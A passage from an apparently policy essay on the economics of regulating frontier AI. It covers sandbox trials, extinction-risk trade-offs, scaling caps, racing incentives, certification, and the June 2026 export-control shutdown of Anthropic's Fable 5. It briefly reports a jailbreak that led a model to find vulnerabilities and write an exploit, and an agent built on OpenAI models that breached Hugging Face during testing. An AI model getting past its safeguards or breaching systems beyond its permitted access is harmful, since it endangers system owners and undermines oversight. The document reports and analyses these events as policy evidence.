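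Both sides could accept a limited trial. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls for small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while the damage can still be limited. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a similar approach. In their model, a regulator decides whether a system can go straight to the public or must start in a sandbox, a restricted trial after which the regulator releases or withdraws the system. They find that a tax cannot achieve the same result, because developers differ in how dangerous they think their systems are and the regulator cannot see what they believe.

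Trials work best for harms that show up at small scale. A hospital can try a diagnostic tool on a few hundred patients, but a flood of AI-written misinformation, or a fault that hits thousands of companies using the same model, might not appear until AI is widely used.

### Growth against survival

These models measure gains and losses in output, so they treat a loss twice as large as exactly twice as bad. That is a poor way to value a risk to everyone's life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth.

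Suppose AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. US estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. At a 2% risk, the loss is 12%, so society should stop at once.

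As people get richer, life becomes more valuable to them compared with further consumption. In the 1% case, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption instead of six. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value:

- **Slowly.** If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way would be about one in three.
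- **Faster.** Under another common assumption, well-being has an upper limit that no amount of money can exceed. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of about 4%.

Jones finds the more cautious assumption more appealing, and under it even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk. But a society that expected AI to cure diseases should accept far more risk. In a version of the model with a one-time risk, halving the yearly death rate raises the highest acceptable risk from about 5% to 29%. Longer lives and extinction both affect survival, so longer lives can offset extinction risk in a way that money cannot.

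The answer also depends on how much a person consumes. Under the cautious assumption, an average American should reject the 2% yearly risk, while someone who consumes half as much should accept it. A worldwide vote could easily have the opposite result from a vote among the rich.

Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and does not offer the model as a verdict on whether to shut AI down. The model is useful because it shows how much the answer depends on assumptions that reasonable people dispute. Anyone who claims that the gains obviously justify the risk, or that no gain could, is relying on one of those assumptions.

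The model also leaves out safety work, which could lower the risk and so make it worthwhile to wait. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much spending on such work is justified. Americans' spending on safety implies that a person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. If the danger from AI comes within the next twenty years, that figure could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce the risk, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones considered, at least 1% of GDP was justified, even without counting the welfare of future generations.

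One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, far more than any estimate of what developers would spend to comply with a frontier AI law. Defenders of oversight can fairly cite this comparison, but Jones's figure is what a society should be willing to pay for measures that reduce the risk, and it doesn't show that a reporting requirement would do so.

### A speed limit that moves

Regulators rarely know as much about a technology as the company building it, but the company's incentives can differ from society's. Suppose a new model will bring $10 billion of gains if it is safe, all of which go to the company. If it is harmful, society loses $100 billion, of which the company bears $20 billion. The company will release the model if it thinks the chance of harm is below one in three, but release benefits society as a whole only if that chance is below about one in eleven. When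 the chance is between those two figures, a company can sincerely believe that the model is probably safe and still take a risk that is bad for society as a whole.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for the best rule when a regulator does not know what the company is learning. In their model, scaling up a technology reveals things about it, and so does waiting, since some side effects take years to appear. Scaling up cannot be undone, while waiting delays the gains.

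They conclude that the regulator should cap how far the company can scale the technology in each period, and revise the cap as the regulator receives its own evidence. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and decides for itself how far to scale. This freedom is useful because the company is more willing than society to take risks, so if it holds back, it has probably learned something that would worry the regulator too. The company must stop at the cap, however optimistic it is.

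This rule gives the best worst-case guarantee. Whatever the company learns, and however much it gains from taking risks, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had steered the technology itself using only its own information. A tax doesn't offer the same protection. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier version of the theory, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe a company that goes a long time without an accident and grows just confident enough to keep paying the tax and pressing ahead, with no upper limit on the eventual losses. This is a realistic danger for harms that are rare and huge, because a lack of accidents is weak evidence about them.

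Among rules with this guarantee, the moving cap is also the only one a regulator would keep to. Under other rules, the regulator may later want to change course, and companies that foresee this can act to influence the change. A cap that always follows the regulator's best plan gives it no reason to abandon the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove this for a technology with a finite number of levels.

The theory guarantees only a result as good as the regulator could have achieved alone, and a regulator with little expertise would set the cap badly. The two economists also stress the importance of expertise in their 2024 article. The theory also ranks rules by their worst case, but a regulator with good information about how a company learns might do better on average with another rule.

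The theory also does not show that a cap should bind today. A 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo think it was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a great deal by building them. An opponent of regulation could say the same about many current proposals. The economists leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

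No American frontier law limits how fast a developer may scale up its models. The vetoed SB 1047 came closest, since it would have barred some releases. A cap that officials revise as they learn would need a law that allows such changes.

### Rivals, regulators and enforcement

Most of these models have a single planner who runs the whole economy, sees the evidence and carries out decisions at no cost. Real governments have rivals and limited staff, and enforcement costs money.

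A country that waits may lose the gains to a foreign competitor and still be harmed by a dangerous system built abroad. But it may also learn from the competitor's mistakes. Gans notes that each country would then be tempted to leave the risk of experimenting to others, so the world would learn too little.

Developers face the same problem with each other. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that it would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange and models two companies that raise the risk of a disaster when they push the technology further. The disaster would end both companies' profits.

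When the risk is high enough, each company wants to stop if the other does. If each can immediately see when the other stops, they both stop at a definite point, though usually later than a company with no rival would. If they are slow to learn that the other has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can become a stable outcome. It becomes the only outcome if each company strongly suspects that the other will never stop.

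Better monitoring doesn't always help rivals stop. A company that can quickly check on its rival may wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that this happens when trust is moderate. Monitoring helps again once it is fast enough. Transparency rules such as California's could in principle help developers trust each other, but the documents published under them do not show whether a company has slowed its research.

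In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), countries are more likely to maintain a mutual pause on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) when winning the race would bring a smaller advantage. Moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither side is sure that racing would be worthwhile. Governments that describe AI as a race for permanent dominance make such a pause harder to sustain.

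*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that a leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, whether AI takes 18 or 36 months to advance through the critical stage at full speed. This estimate is less informative than it looks because the model already assumes that the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government can limit both the danger from AI and the delay to its development. His scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of losing control of AI if development runs at full speed for 18 months. A regulator caps the monthly risk at about 1%, and limits the delay to a year so that a rival cannot take the lead.

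Meeting the cap would take about 17 months of safety research with all of the developer's computing power, and the two limits leave 30 months in total. In theory, both promises could be kept only if safety research were at least a little more than half as productive as the scenario assumes. A workable plan, in which the developer studies safety first and then repeats its original development path with its larger stock of chips, would need research to be somewhat more productive than that. At the minimum productivity for that plan, one version of it cuts the risk from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

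Few people outside the AI safety community would accept the 75%, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The structure of his argument still holds with other numbers, though. A government that promises both safety and speed is betting on how fast researchers can solve problems they do not yet fully understand.

A regulator could also delay a product and fail to use the time to learn about it. In Gans's model, with a 30% chance of harm and irreversible adoption, waiting for laboratory tests is worth 0.63. If the government imposed the same pause but nobody ran the tests, the pause would be worth 0.09, less than the 0.28 from a partial start. Deregulators are right to worry about this, because such a delay postpones the product's benefits without showing whether it is safe.

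Some rules are harder to enforce than others, and Li Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe. For a full pause, inspectors must know that no chips are training or improving models, and data centers are large enough to find. For a minimum share of computing spent on safety, they must judge which work counts as safety research, and developers have an incentive to apply that label broadly. For a cap on risk, they must measure the risk itself, which no one yet knows how to do reliably. Under the enacted state laws, officials need only check that a company has published its documents, followed its own framework and reported incidents. This gives them some of the information that the planner already has in most of these models.

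## How oversight can protect markets

Most of these models include only one benefit of a rule, the harm it prevents. Defenders of oversight give three reasons why it also helps markets work: buyers will not pay for safety they cannot see, one developer's accident can drive customers away from every developer, and officials without settled rules tend to improvise. Opponents have a serious objection to each of these reasons.

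### Buyers who cannot judge safety

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to explain how good products can disappear when only the seller knows which ones are good. The same could happen with AI systems. Suppose half of the systems for sale are safe. A safe system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to make, while an unsafe one is worth 20 and costs 10. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 60. Companies selling safe systems would lose 10 on each sale, so they leave the market. Buyers then realize that only unsafe systems remain, and they offer 20.

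Each sale adds the difference between a system's worth and its cost, which is 30 for a safe system and 10 for an unsafe one. If buyers could see which systems were safe, the market would add 2,000. Once the safe companies have left, it adds 500. If a trusted inspector can certify a safe system for a fee of 5, a safe company can pay the fee, sell for 100 and keep 25. The safe companies then come back, and the market adds 1,750.

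The benefit depends on how common unsafe systems are. If 70 of the 100 companies are safe, the average system is worth 76, and safe companies stay in the market without inspection. They would still pay for certificates, because a certified system sells for 100 instead of 76, but since no safe company had left the market, the fees would be a pure loss.

| Situation | Value added if 50 companies are safe | Value added if 70 companies are safe |
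|---|---|---|
| Buyers can see which systems are safe | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Buyers cannot tell, and nobody inspects | 500 | 2,400 |
| Safe companies buy a certificate | 1,750 | 2,050 |

With these numbers, certification adds value only if fewer than 62.5% of companies are safe. A supporter of oversight therefore has to show that distrust is keeping good products off the market, not just that buyers are badly informed.

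Opponents reply that private auditors can do the checking. A safe company in the example gains 25 by spending 5, so it would do so without a law. Software companies already pay for security audits because their business customers ask to see the results.

The weakness of private auditing is that the seller usually pays the auditor. Suppose every unsafe company also applies for a certificate, and the auditor wrongly passes some of them. Buyers will then pay less for the certificate because it is less reliable. In the example, safe companies stay as long as the auditor passes no more than about 45% of the unsafe ones. An auditor can therefore be fairly careless and still keep safe companies in the market, but not if it passes nearly everyone. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage securities while the banks that issued them paid the fees. The government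 could limit its role to keeping auditors independent, as Illinois does by banning financial ties between auditors and developers.

A certificate cannot deal with harm to people outside the sale. If each unsafe system did 15 of damage to strangers, society would lose 5 on every sale, but a fully informed buyer would still be willing to pay 20 for the system. The state laws on frontier AI address catastrophes of this kind, which would mostly hurt people who are not customers.

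Customers may even see a safeguard as a defect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions many complaints that the safeguards on its Fable 5 model were too broad. The company had also decided to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse, a policy it said carried "real costs for us with customers". The argument about uninformed buyers therefore fits a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool much better than it fits protection against biological weapons. Defenders of frontier rules have to rely on the externality, the harm to outsiders.

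Surveys give limited support to the claim that trust increases the use of AI. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne study with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, and 70% thought it needed regulation. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen while use had risen.

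If distrust strongly discouraged adoption, use should not have grown so fast. Defenders can answer that people will try a free chatbot they don't trust but won't let it handle their medical records or savings, and that these more sensitive uses are the valuable ones. The survey cannot settle this because it does not show what the same people would have done under stricter rules. The App Association's survey has the same limitation. Most managers in it expected rules to speed up AI adoption, but they had no customers with AI-specific protections to compare with customers who lacked them.

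### When one company's accident hurts the others

Companies in the same industry share part of their reputation. Suppose five developers can each buy a $20 million safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of an accident at that company by 0.1 percentage points. An accident would cost the developer that caused it $10 billion. It would also cost each of the other four $5 billion, because frightened customers would leave and legislators would pass rules that bind every developer.

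As in the liability example, a developer deciding alone doesn't buy the safeguard, because it costs $20 million a year and saves the developer only $10 million. If all five developers buy it, each also saves $20 million from the safeguards at the other four, and so comes out $10 million ahead. A rule that binds all five could therefore make all of them richer, even without counting the public harm it prevents.

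Nuclear power is the usual example. In March 1979 a cooling failure partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant released little radiation, but the federal regulator paused the licensing of new reactors and ordered changes at plants nationwide. Later that year the industry founded its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of this effort *Hostages of Each Other*.

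The American nuclear industry never returned to its earlier growth, partly because of safety requirements. By one estimate, meeting nuclear standards adds 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel. Materials are only a modest part of a reactor's cost, though. Redesigns during construction, and the interest that builds up during the delay, can add much more.

Supporters of AI oversight conclude from this history that one operator's failure can burden a whole industry for decades, so early rules are a small burden compared with the harm they could prevent. Opponents conclude that the accident released little radiation and that the response to it did more damage. The country went on burning coal, which kills many more people through air pollution than American reactors ever have. Opponents can also point out that the accident happened even though nuclear plants already had a federal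 regulator with licensing powers in 1979.

Both sides tend to overstate the effect of Three Mile Island. Utilities had already cut their reactor orders sharply in the mid-1970s, as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. The safety standards behind the 23% and 41% premiums had also been building up before the accident, so those premiums don't measure its cost.

The main objection to the shared-reputation argument is that companies with so much at stake can police one another. Nuclear operators do this through an industry institute, but federal regulators back it. Rivals can also gain from a competitor's trouble, which weakens their interest in preventing it. In June 2026 Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells competing models, told the White House about a weakness in an Anthropic model. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has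 a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), said it did Amazon little harm if the leading AI company had trouble. The events that followed are the best evidence so far on the third argument, that officials without settled rules will improvise.

### The export order of June 2026

On June 2, President Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government access to a model before launch. According to Compliance Week, it directed the Treasury and two security agencies to design a voluntary scheme that gives federal agencies up to 30 days of access. Nobody had yet designed the scheme when Anthropic released two models on June 9.

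Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same system with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was available only to selected organizations for defending their own software. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

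On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got an Anthropic model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code that exploited one. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

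The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, to require a license before any foreign citizen could use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality that evening, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

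The two sides still disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders normally ask. Dozens of security executives signed a letter making a similar point. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access.

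The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Michael Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two other explanations circulating at the time: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission, and that the order continued an older quarrel over the Pentagon's use of Claude. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government never raised the issue.

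On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

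### What the shutdown cost

The only measurement of the shutdown's effect on customers found almost none. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best model, throughout. It counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, and how many were accepted within seven days. The acceptance rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 available than during the shutdown, but the margin of error ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true difference could be zero. The Fable users each opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the shutdown, compared with 4.8 before the model's release.

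The finding fits the earlier point that people lose little when they can switch to something nearly as good, and most of these programmers moved to Opus 4.8. But the acceptance rate is a coarse measure. Over 90% of their pull requests were already accepted before Fable 5 existed, so a better model could hardly raise the rate. In a sample, the programmers had approved 95% of the changes themselves. The study does not measure hours saved or the quality of the code. Three days was also too short for anyone to build much around the new model, so a shutdown six months later might have done far more damage.

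Many users did not go back to Fable 5 for most of their work. Before the shutdown, 82.3% of these programmers' pull requests named the model, and in the two weeks after its return only 26.9% did. There are simpler explanations for this drop than lost trust. The study selected people for using Fable 5 in those first days, which inflates the first figure. After July 7 most subscribers had to pay extra for the model, and the new classifier blocked more harmless requests than the old one. Anthropic acknowledged the extra blocking, a lasting harm from the episode that the 19 days do not reflect.

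Some businesses had no easy substitute. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had Canadian citizens working as developers in Canada, and it told a court that losing access stopped their work (The Next Web (2026)). Legion sued the government but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge decided in that case whether the order was legal. Security teams also lost a tool, and Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, said that removing a model that finds flaws hurts defenders as well as attackers.

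Nobody seems to have published a figure for the revenue that Anthropic lost. Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch* reported that the company offered partial refunds to customers who had upgraded after June 9 and then cancelled. Its other models kept selling. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) describes rapidly growing sales in the company's filing for an initial public offering. This growth does not show that the shutdown had no effect on revenue, since sales might have risen faster without it. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* makes the same point about two revenue readings taken two and a half months apart.

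FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) tried to estimate the harm to investors by comparing its forecasts from before and after the order. The expected value of the company hardly changed, but the chance of an IPO by May 21, 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, and the low end of the likely valuation fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the government lifted the controls, the low end recovered to about $720 billion, regaining roughly three quarters of the loss. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected in June. These estimates come from one model and were made without a share price to check them against, but they suggest that the order harmed investors mainly by making very bad outcomes look more likely.

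Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the government could act in a similar way again, which could bring "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that European businesses were unsettled to learn that a foreign government could cut off systems they used daily, without warning or appeal. A customer can press a supplier to repair a technical failure, but the supplier cannot fix a withdrawal that the law requires, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that European and Asian customers now look for less erratic sources, including cheap Chinese models. This is plausible, but Anthropic's growing sales suggest that any shift to other suppliers has been slow so far.

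### Would settled rules have prevented it?

Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, blames the absence of a federal law. He argues that without one, the government can control AI companies only through legal contortions, and the companies are exposed whenever policymakers change their minds. Hoefer more specifically blames the lack of a published standard for which test results lead to which restrictions, since the government already had an office that tests frontier models.

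Officials writing such a standard would have had to decide whether to compare a model with others already available, which the June order left open. They could restrict a model only when it lets attackers do something that other available models do not. Fable 5 would probably have passed that test, since Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. Or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is on the market. Fable 5 might have failed that test, but so would many models that stayed on sale. Hoefer sees a real case for the stricter approach, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

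A settled procedure could also have given developers a deadline to repair a flaw of this kind while Fable 5 stayed online. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train a classifier that satisfied the government, and it might have produced the same one under such a deadline. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

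Settled rules might not have prevented the shutdown. The three state laws would have made no difference, because they do not bind the Commerce Department. A federal licensing law might have led to the jailbreak's discovery before June 9, but Anthropic had already worked with American and British officials and private testers for thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak that broadly unlocked the model's abilities. New jailbreak techniques will also keep appearing after release. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls, officials who believed they faced an emergency could still have sent the same letter.

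Opponents of regulation conclude instead that this is what officials do when they have power over releases. The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic: in February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Defense Department had declared the company a risk to its supply chain. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that his department had kicked Anthropic out "forever". The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that risk measures can also serve as political leverage over an industry. One person told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies "will not screw with the White House".

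Other developers seem to have taken notice. On June 26, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, another company previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. This is some evidence for the shared-reputation argument, since an alleged flaw in one company's model changed how another launched its own. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that this style of regulation has a "chilling effect" on research, because a company may hesitate to release a model that the government could switch off.

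Officials were able to block Anthropic's Mythos without an AI law, which is a problem for the case for deregulation. They relied on export statutes written for other purposes, and on a reading of them that Mayer Brown calls novel. The Commerce Department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export, and a bill to give it power over remote use was still pending in Congress. Without AI regulation, Anthropic was therefore still subject to government power but had no rule it could hold officials to. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the June 26 letter did little to settle what authority the government has.

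The argument therefore depends on how a new law would change the power officials already have. A law that lists the grounds for blocking a model, sets deadlines and lets the company appeal would make another June 12 less likely if it also replaced the improvised use of export controls. A law that only added a licensing office would give the same officials a second way to block models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI and that better domestic rules need not stifle competition, which supports replacing the controls.

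Even a well-designed review procedure can cost more than the improvised response it prevents. In the earlier example of a $50 billion model, a 19-day shutdown loses about $2.6 billion, while a 30-day delay loses $4.1 billion, and a compulsory review could delay every such model, including the harmless ones. Defenders can reply that a planned delay does less damage per day than a sudden shutdown because customers have not yet built anything on the model. They can also argue that a review run alongside the developer's own tests might cause little delay. Still, it is hard to justify delaying every launch by a month on the evidence of this episode alone.

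### Does deregulation feed a financial bubble?

A broader version of the market-protection argument holds that light regulation has pushed the prices of AI companies above what they are worth. Sinha (2025), in *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble*, begins with a speech in which Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr observed that significant deregulation came before the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and the financial crisis of 2008. Sinha suggests that AI may follow the same pattern and that safety rules would help by "tempering unsustainable market valuations".

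The claim holds only if AI companies are overvalued and deregulation is a cause. As evidence of overvaluation, Sinha cited an MIT study in which most companies had seen no real benefit from their spending on AI, though he noted doubts about its methods. He also doubted that paying customers could ever cover the cost of large models. That argument looks weaker now, because Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit in the third quarter of 2026.

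Real profits do not rule out a bubble, because investors can overpay for a good business. At that quarter's pace, Anthropic would earn about $7.4 billion a year before interest and tax, so each trillion dollars of valuation is about 135 times that profit. Such a price makes sense only if profits grow many times over. They may, given how fast sales have risen, but investors who pay that price will lose a great deal if they don't.

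The evidence that deregulation caused the high prices is weak. The boom began before the second Trump administration, while President Biden's order on AI was still in force. Investment by European funds in local AI companies also grew sharply in 2025, when the AI Act's first duties took effect. Enthusiasm for the technology explains this growth better than American policy does.

Barr's three crises also come from a different kind of deregulation. Looser banking rules let lenders take bigger risks with borrowed money and other people's deposits, so their losses spread to the whole economy. A frontier AI law does not limit how much a company borrows or what investors pay for its shares. Rules on bank lending and financial disclosure would do more about a bubble than such a law would. The list of crises also leaves out deregulation that did not cause one, such as when the United States freed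 airlines from price controls in 1978 and trucking companies in 1980.

Sinha's argument does expose a problem in the opponents' accounting. They treat a fall in share prices after a new rule as destroyed value. Suppose investors price a company at $100 billion when its future profits are worth $70 billion. A rule costs the company $5 billion and also makes investors look harder at its risks, so the price drops to $65 billion. The rule destroyed only $5 billion of the $35 billion fall. The other $30 billion was overpricing, although shareholders who bought at the inflated price still lose money.

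Safety rules could also prevent the event that bursts a bubble. Sinha counts eight of the ten American companies worth more than $1 trillion as AI businesses, so a serious accident at one developer could lower share prices across much of the stock market at once by damaging the reputation of the whole industry, as happened with nuclear power. A rule that made such an accident less likely would protect even savers who have never bought an AI product. The amount of protection depends on how much the rule lowers the chance of an accident, which nobody has measured for any law now in force.

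## What early, flexible oversight looks like in practice

Legislators have to choose frontier AI rules before they know how well those rules will work. Supporters of flexible oversight want to make mistakes easy to correct by letting officials tighten, loosen or drop a requirement as evidence comes in. Each of their main designs reduces a particular problem but leaves others unsolved.

### Who has to comply

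A threshold that suits today's companies may soon be a poor fit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the expert group that advised Governor Newsom before SB 53, therefore recommended that governments keep the power to change a threshold's value, and to replace the measure itself if it stops tracking risk. The group considered computing power the most attractive cost-based measure for now, but better when combined with other measures.

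California's legislators followed only part of this advice. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them. The EU is more flexible, because the European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold itself.

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the best-developed federal bill, sets an initial threshold of 10^26 operations and lets a Commerce Department official raise it but never lower it. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 3×10^26 operations today would take 10^26 next year and about 3×10^25 the year after, well below the threshold. The bill directs the official to consider such advances, but the official could respond only by raising the threshold, which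 would exempt still more models. The ban on lowering it does protect small companies from officials who want to expand their own reach.

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this difficulty by regulating companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they propose that a law apply to a developer based on characteristics such as its spending on AI research and development. Training compute has become a weaker guide to a model's ability, because developers now improve models a great deal after the main training run. Many dangers also come from a company's conduct, such as how it guards its model weights. The approach could also save money, because a company would need to write its general procedures only once, however many models it released.

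The AI Kill Switch Act shows the weakness of covering only products on sale. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. But the breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

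The FRONTIER Act combines both approaches. Any developer of a model above the compute threshold has basic duties. Heavier duties apply to a company that, over the past three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A startup with $20 million in yearly revenue and $400 million in yearly development spending would face the heavier federal duties but not California's. If it needed the $10 million compliance staff from the earlier example, a deliberately high figure, the cost would equal half its revenue but only 2.5% of its development budget. The share of its development budget is the better guide to whether the startup could cope, because investors fund most of its spending.

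A test based on a company's revenue or development spending can still miss a small developer that builds something dangerous cheaply, which was part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047. California has had revenue tests in force since January 2026, while a test based on development spending has only been proposed in bills.

### Disclosure first, stricter duties later

Legislators who know little about a technology can begin by making companies publish what they do, then add more demanding duties if the reports are alarming. This limits the damage from a badly chosen rule, because a company that only has to report can keep building what it wants. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around this first step, the publication of safety frameworks.

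The weak point is the second step, because SB 53 has no mechanism for moving from disclosure to stricter duties. Supporters of stronger law object that it sets no minimum safety standard. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked Congress to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards.

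The July FRONTIER text offers a middle course. The Commerce official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year. Officials would learn about more near misses than under the state laws, because developers would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Each day of a violation would count separately, so a month of noncompliance could cost $30 million, while California caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

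Companies can fairly complain that they cannot know what a rule will require in two years if officials can tighten it. Shen links this kind of regulatory uncertainty to higher expected returns, and so to lower company values. Legislators could reduce it by stating in advance what evidence would trigger a stricter duty, such as a loss-of-control incident that injures someone, but none of the three state laws does so.

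### Review by licensed organizations

A developer's published framework may be inadequate, and a government agency may lack the staff to tell. Some legislators would therefore license private groups, called independent verification organizations, to judge it. This would limit delay because reviewers would work alongside the developer and would not have to approve each release. Andrew Freedman co-founded Fathom, which promotes the idea. In comments collected by Capitol Releases, he argues that even perfect rules will fail if they cannot change, and that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology.

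Under the July FRONTIER text, for example, an organization would apply to the Commerce Department with a plan for measuring risk and proof that it is independent of the AI industry. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire such an organization. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than three times the revenue threshold.

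The organization would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any weakness, and the organization would have seven days to judge the answer. The developer would have to send its response to the government and publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The bill lists no penalty for not making a recommended fix, though the department's rules might require some corrections.

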